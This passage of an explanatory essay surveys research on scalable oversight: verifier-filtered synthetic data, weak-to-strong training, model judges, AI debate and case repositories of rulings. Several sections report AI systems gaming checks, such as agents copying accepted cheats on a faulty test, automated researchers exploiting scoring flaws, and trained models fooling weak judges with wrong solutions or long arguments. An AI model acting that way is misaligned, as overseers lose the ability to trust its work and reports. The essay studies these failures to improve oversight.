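Developers can also filter repeatedly. In each round, a model writes new training data, a verifier discards what looks wrong, and the developer retrains the model on the rest. Without the verifier, quality tends to decline. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on ten million unchecked, machine-written arithmetic examples did worse than the model that had written them. When a verifier selected the examples, the new model began to outperform the old one once the selection scored about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Selection only slightly better than random was not enough in this case, because the new model introduced errors of its own when copying the old one, and the selection had to make up for them.

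Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens after many cycles. They studied linear regression, where the model only has to estimate a few numbers. The verifier has its own view of those numbers and accepts any data point that is close enough to what it would expect. The process is a Markov chain, and a simple version of it works like the school speed limit that each judge moved part of the way towards his or her own preference:

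*θ*′ = *θ*<sub>c</sub> + *ρ*(*θ* − *θ*<sub>c</sub>)

where *θ* is the current estimate, *θ*<sub>c</sub> is the verifier's view and *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1. Each cycle removes part of the distance between the two.

Suppose a model is estimating what a taxi charges per mile. The true fare is $2.00, the verifier's view is $2.10, and *ρ* is 0.8.

| First estimate | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles | Long run |
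|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $2.23 | $2.14 | $2.10 |
| $1.80 | $2.00 | $2.07 | $2.10 |
| $1.98 | $2.06 | $2.09 | $2.10 |

The estimate in the top row improves but stops 10 cents from the truth. The estimate in the middle row reaches the right answer and then continues toward a wrong one, so a developer who stopped after five cycles would do better than one who continued. In the bottom row, the model started out more accurate than the verifier, and every cycle shown makes it less accurate.

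Yi and colleagues call this end point the verifier's "knowledge center". They proved that the estimate converges to it if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but doesn't change the end point.

Their proof doesn't cover language models or image generators, but experiments with both showed the early gains and the plateau. In one, a model that had learned to draw handwritten digits from 500 real images was retrained 40 times on its own drawings, using only the 10% that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model's error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed, and without any verifier the drawings deteriorated badly. In the other experiment, a small language model that summarised news articles improved over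 several cycles and then levelled off. Its verifier compared each summary with a human-written one, so it had much more information than a typical weak evaluator.

### Students that outperform their teachers

A model trained on a weak evaluator's labels can sometimes become more accurate than the evaluator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) tested this by training GPT-4, then a leading model, on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. The experiment was a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

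Researchers measure the result by the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives as

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student would reach with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, which is what a reward model does.

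The student's extra accuracy comes partly from what it learned in pre-training, its earlier training on large amounts of text. The weak labels mainly indicate which part of that knowledge to use. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof for a simplified model and with tests on hundreds of partly trained language models, in which the effect appeared only after enough pre-training. In the theory, the student improves at first and then stops at a level set by the teacher's bias, while the teacher's random errors matter less.

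Some of the improvement does come from what the teacher knows. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. The students correctly answered 72% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and a student trained on correct labels got right, and 42% of the questions where the reverse was true. Students gained more when their mistakes differed more from the teacher's.

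A teacher may also have to label material unlike anything it was trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this with 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blurring. The student did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of them.

Better training methods can recover more of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four of the best existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap with a pair of small open models. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the problem for another five days, or 800 hours between them, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. However, the copies could test their ideas on an evaluation server that used the correct answers to score them, so the search for a training method had an accurate judge even though the student had a weak teacher. Anthropic also found that the copies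 sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring in ways nobody had expected. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains then vanished in production.

### What a model judge can save

Correct labels from experts are expensive, so developers would like to use model judges in place of most of these labels when measuring how good a new model is. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge can't replace most of the expert labels if it is no more accurate than the model it is judging.

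Using the judge's uncorrected verdicts can give badly wrong results. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and two newer models also get those 80 right. Model A gets five of the other 20 right and model B gets 15, so their true scores are 85% and 95%. If the developer marks them against the judge's answers, each model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, so model A scores 95% and model B scores 85%, which reverses their ranking.

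A developer can correct the judge with a small set of true labels. The method takes the judge's average verdict over a large set of answers and adjusts it by the judge's average error on the small set. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the number of true labels needed for a given precision falls at best to

*n*′ = *n*(1 − *r*²)

where *n* is the number needed without the judge and *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues showed that no other unbiased method does better when the labelled answers are a random sample. They also showed that *r*² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then save at most half of the true labels.

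The table shows why the judge's overall accuracy is so uninformative. The model being evaluated is right 90% of the time, and so is each judge.

| Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | True labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 94% | 50% | 800 |
| 90% | 10% | 610 |
| 89% | 0% | 560 |

The judge in the top row approves every answer. It is right 90% of the time only because 90% of the answers are correct, and it saves nothing.

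In tests on a multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot comparisons, the possible saving in true labels was usually less than half. It was clearly higher only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The tests used 2024 models, but the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, not on their generation. The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with many mathematical proofs. It is also looser if the judge is more accurate than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to three quarters of the true labels.

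A few true labels can also reveal a judge's bias. When a judge prefers longer answers, comparisons alone can't show whether it is rewarding length or the longer answers are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves this and proposes testing each judge on a small set of trusted labels. Among 15 language models, the cheap ones strongly favoured long answers and the most capable ones did not. Correcting the bias takes some outside information, as it did with the judges who leaned towards defendants.

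### Judges that make the same mistakes

Consulting several model judges would help more if they made different mistakes. To measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, researchers must allow for the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the agreement expected by chance is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 95% of questions, their agreement is 13 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.72. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

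They found that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama scored 51% and the smaller model 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The pattern held for all nine judges after they controlled for differences in accuracy, and it extended to similar models from other developers. A judge that shares a model's misconception will accept the resulting wrong answer, which raises *f* where the model most needs correction.

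Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Better judges should have a larger *t* − *f* on average, but each one added to a panel may provide less new information. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading model judges were worth only about two independent votes.

This problem is worse when a model grades itself. In some methods, the model answers a question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. This can help for a while because a model's scattered mistakes rarely match. But if the most common answer is wrong, training makes it even more common. In one long run, the accuracy of these rewards fell from about 80% to 48% while the rewards kept rising. Training didn't collapse when developers obtained true labels for a carefully chosen 20% of the problems, but it did when they chose the 20% at random.

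### After one accepted cheat

A mistaken verdict can also spread without training if other AI systems can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The agents had instructions not to write code specially to pass it, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

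When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The accepted cheat worked much like a precedent in a court that always follows its last ruling. The instructions hadn't changed, but the agents had learned from one decision what the system would allow.

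Correcting the decision afterwards only partly worked. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents learned from the record how to cheat as well as that cheating was allowed, since it included code that passed the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% if it was labelled "accepted".

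The effect on later tasks was weaker. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference mostly disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat after a few rounds, but none of them cheated on the next problem.

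Most of these results come from a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all concern programming problems with a faulty test. Susceptibility also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid did not train any models on the agents' work, so the experiments don't show whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if developers used them as training data. A study in Gupta and Joshi's review suggests they might. Researchers trained six models on examples of which only 1.2% contained cheating, and two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The phrase that fooled the evaluator in the earlier example started in one answer in a thousand and took about 29 rounds to become as common as correct answers. It would have taken about three rounds if agents had already copied it from each other until it appeared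 in 30% of answers, with 60% still correct.

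## AI debate and stored rulings before a weak judge

Lawyers help a judge by pointing out mistakes in each other's arguments, and AI models can do the same for a weak judge. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

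*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a long program. A second model, the critic, objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first model replies that the function relies on a library that, according to its documentation, returns the right value. The critic answers that the documentation is for a different version of the library than the one in use. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

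### Why the truth might win

AI debate assumes that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. A false answer must contain an error, and a capable opponent can show it to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes this assumption as holding when both sides debate as well as possible, in which case the best debaters would never lie.

Some mathematical results support this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only short calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who wins from a given position in many board games. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge has to inspect very little of a debate, even for complex tasks. But the judges in these proofs never misread the part they inspect.

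John Goodman's argument about courts also relied on one side arguing better, because that side had more at stake and spent more on its case. AI debaters are often copies of one model with the same word limit and the same reward for winning. In Goodman's account, equal stakes would give each side a 50% chance of winning, so any advantage for the right answer in AI debate has to come from its being right. But a debater with a bad case also can't outspend its opponent the way a factory can outspend a household.

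### Debates about a hidden text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, one for the correct answer and one for a tempting wrong answer, and a tool showed the judge which of their quotations came from the story. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

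| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side, but less accurate in consultancy.

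The hidden story probably explains much of debate's success here. A debater with the correct answer could win by quoting the sentence that settled the question, and the tool guaranteed that the quotation was real. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, some of which, such as mathematics and logic, had no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but on the other tasks it gave a small advantage or none.

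The researchers acknowledged that debate's advantage over consultancy is not very impressive when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so they also let the models choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only a consultant was equally convinced by right and wrong answers, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart. When an opponent argued back, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

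### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two.

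Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the critic-judge pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less on its own once a critic had spoken. Where debate worked, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and right ones almost as often. A single critique did as well as a full debate with rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the earlier results fit their explanation that a critic is useful if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can confirm it.

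Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements together instead of arguing against each other. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

People seem to benefit from debate even without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. When groups read a debate and then took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

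Debate helped model judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When panels of similar models discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The reverse happened in panels of different models.

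### Winning for the wrong reasons

A debater can also win through presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. An effect of that size would lower a judge's accuracy from 60% to about 51% if only the side with the wrong answer used such rewriting.

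Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a trick chosen at random would probably work less well. But training selects tricks in a similar way, since it reinforces whatever wins.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied training a model on a weak judge's verdicts. They used mathematics problems with known answers so they could measure the judge's mistakes, but they didn't train the model on those answers. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a critic earned rewards for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

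Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. It matters more that accuracy didn't fall after the peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate had this effect only when the researchers limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The word limit works like a cap on legal spending. The researchers think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge in this way unless developers restrict them. They also note that 150 words may not be enough for a critic to explain a subtle mistake.

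### What prover-estimator debate asks of the judge

A dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a long argument. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither can work out which. An honest opponent who has to pick one claim to attack will probably pick a true one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

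Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with it. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to his error. Bob's score is the opposite of hers. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

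Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob doesn't have to find it, because he can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the tenth time, so she gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's gains close to zero without using much more computing power than she does, while an honest Alice can earn a positive reward. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which they have corrected.)

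An honest Alice can count on this reward only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. A proof with 20 steps that must all be correct isn't stable. Bob could claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which, so he gives each step a 95% chance of being right even though he says the proof is certainly wrong. Evidence from many independent studies is more stable, because a few of them can be wrong without changing the conclusion.

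The judge in this protocol doesn't need to understand the original question. In every round but the last, the score depends on whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. In the last round, a person decides whether one small claim is true, and the proof assumes that decision is correct. Cooter and colleagues similarly simplified the judge's task by having a court compare the cost and benefit of one more lifeguard instead of working out the ideal number. Both approaches give the judge easier questions, but the judge still has to answer them correctly.

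The last round also offers the largest reward, so errors there do the most damage. In an online discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked what would happen if people always considered claims with a negative tone improbable. Irving replied that such systematic bias was a big issue and could make the outcome unsafe however well the debate worked. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

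In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models with this protocol. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's rewards stayed near or below zero. A larger language model replaced the human judge, and its verdicts were only weakly related to the truth. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But their models often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one, so the experiment is weak evidence of how more capable models would do.

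### Rulings as precedents for AI

A debate settles one question, but a developer could store the result and use it to guide later decisions. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes a process in which experts, members of the public and language models assemble a collection of precedents for AI systems to follow, alongside more general written principles. It calls this an early attempt. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) traces the idea to the common law and to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's defence of reasoning by analogy. The approach is appealing because people who disagree about a principle can often agree about a case. They may disagree about privacy, for example, but agree that a chatbot shouldn't help a man find the new address of a former partner who is hiding from him.

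Other researchers have borrowed methods that courts use to interpret statutes. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers for training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that this process has no equivalent of precedent or appeal courts to keep interpretations consistent. The researchers asked five language models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's. For 20 of the principles, the models' verdicts were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations.

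He and colleagues then gave the models instructions based on legal rules of interpretation, such as reading a principle narrowly. They tested 12 instructions on the five most disputed principles, using 5,000 conversations. The models generally agreed with each other more when given an instruction, though some instructions worked only for certain principles. Rewriting vague principles also made verdicts more consistent.

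The experiments measured disagreement among five models by entropy, which is zero when all five agree, 0.72 bits when they split four to one and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. Entropy is also zero if all five misread the principle in the same way, so the experiments show that legal methods can make AI rulings more consistent, but not that the rulings are right.

### A store of rulings under review

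Suppose a developer stores 1,000 rulings about what a chatbot should do, and 800 of them are right. Each month users challenge 3% of the wrong rulings and 1% of the right ones, and a reviewer upholds or reverses each challenged ruling. In the first month, users challenge six wrong rulings and eight right ones. A reviewer who flips a coin corrects three wrong rulings on average and reverses four right ones. The store keeps getting worse until only 75% of the rulings are right, as the earlier odds formula predicts.

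If *q*<sub>B</sub> and *q*<sub>G</sub> are the reviewer's chances of overturning a wrong and a right ruling, review improves the store at first if

200 × 0.03 × *q*<sub>B</sub> > 800 × 0.01 × *q*<sub>G</sub>

This simplifies to 6*q*<sub>B</sub> > 8*q*<sub>G</sub>, so the reviewer breaks even when *q*<sub>B</sub>/*q*<sub>G</sub> is 4 to 3.

| Wrong rulings overturned | Right rulings overturned | Change in right rulings in the first month | Long-run share of right rulings |
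|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −1.0 | 75% |
| 55% | 45% | −0.3 | 79% |
| 57% | 43% | 0 | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | +3.2 | 92% |

The reviewer in the second row is informative but still makes the store slightly worse. A reviewer who is equally accurate on right and wrong rulings has to be right about 57% of the time to leave it as it was. The people who read a debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right 57.6% of the time. With that accuracy, they would leave the store at about 80%, so all their work would change almost nothing. The weighted votes, which were right 65.3% of the time, would raise it to about 85%. (The experiment used different questions, so these figures only indicate the size of the effect.)

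The more accurate the stored rulings are, the more accurate the reviewer has to be. If users still challenge wrong rulings three times as often as right ones, a reviewer has to be right 75% of the time to avoid making a store that is 90% right less accurate, and 86% of the time if the store is 95% right. A developer who improves the original rulings but not the reviewer may therefore have to stop reviewing them.

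### Who challenges and who reviews

These results depend partly on who can bring a challenge. A user knows when a chatbot has refused a request and can complain. Someone the answer would harm, such as the former partner in hiding, usually doesn't know about the conversation. In cases where the chatbot should refuse, users might therefore challenge right rulings three times as often as wrong ones. If so, even the reviewer with the 80% and 20% rates would leave only 57% of rulings in those cases right. The developer could let outside organisations bring challenges on behalf of people who aren't users, much as an environmental group can sue for many households.

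Users may also challenge rulings regardless of whether they are right. If they challenge right and wrong rulings equally often, a reviewer has to be right 80% of the time just to keep 80% of the stored rulings right. Automated challenges make this worse because they take so little effort. If a reviewer overturns right rulings 20% of the time, somebody who challenges a right ruling ten times has an 89% chance of overturning it at least once. The developer could limit repeat challenges or require new evidence for each one.

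A model that reviews its own rulings is convenient but will tend to repeat its original mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on seven questions in eight and only 10% of the time on the eighth, so it is right 80% of the time overall. If it reviews its rulings by attempting each question afresh, and users challenge wrong rulings three times as often as right ones, the share of correct rulings in the store settles at 87.5%. A reviewer with 80% accuracy on every question would bring it to 92%. The model does worse because, on the hard questions, it usually upholds its mistakes and overturns its rare right answers. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer or critic that knows more than the original judge would be a better choice.

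The store should also keep the earlier verdicts and the evidence for them, so that one mistaken review can't cancel several independent verdicts that were right. But models that use the store for guidance probably shouldn't see overturned rulings. In Vaid's experiments, many agents copied a cheat from the record even after an audit had overturned the ruling that accepted it.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

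Litigants choose their own disputes and pay for them, which is why Rubin and Priest expected bad rules to attract more lawsuits. AI debaters have no such stake in a rule. The developer chooses the question, assigns the sides and pays for the debate, and the debaters don't settle minor disputes before they reach the judge. The developer therefore has to create selective litigation deliberately, for example by sending a reviewer the rulings that other models rate least likely to be correct.

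However, unlike a court, a developer can review a random sample of rulings, including ones that nobody has challenged. This avoids Hadfield's problem that courts see only the disputes that existing rules produce. A developer can also give a reviewer hundreds of questions with known answers and measure *q*<sub>B</sub> and *q*<sub>G</sub> directly. Researchers who study courts have had to infer these values from decisions whose merits they disagree about.

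AI judges also face a pressure that human judges don't. A lawyer may appear before the same judge a few dozen times, and the judge can learn to distrust her. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, the judge never changed, while training kept adjusting the debaters to its verdicts. In such training, a small bias that would rarely decide a court case can become the main thing a debater learns to exploit.

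In the examples with 400 jurisdictions, a bad ruling changed the law in one of them, and people elsewhere could compare the results. A company that uses one store of rulings for every copy of its chatbot applies a bad ruling to all its users at once, and it cannot compare results unless it deliberately runs different versions. It can correct the ruling just as quickly, while a court that overturns a precedent may disrupt contracts and investments that relied on it.

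Finally, the developer needs an answer key to test reviewers. Mathematics and programming problems often have one, but the questions in a case repository often concern privacy, fairness or acceptable risk, on which people disagree. A developer can ask a panel of people to decide some of these cases and then test reviewers against the panel's answers. *q*<sub>B</sub> and *q*<sub>G</sub> would then measure agreement with that panel, so the choice of its members would partly determine which rulings count as right.
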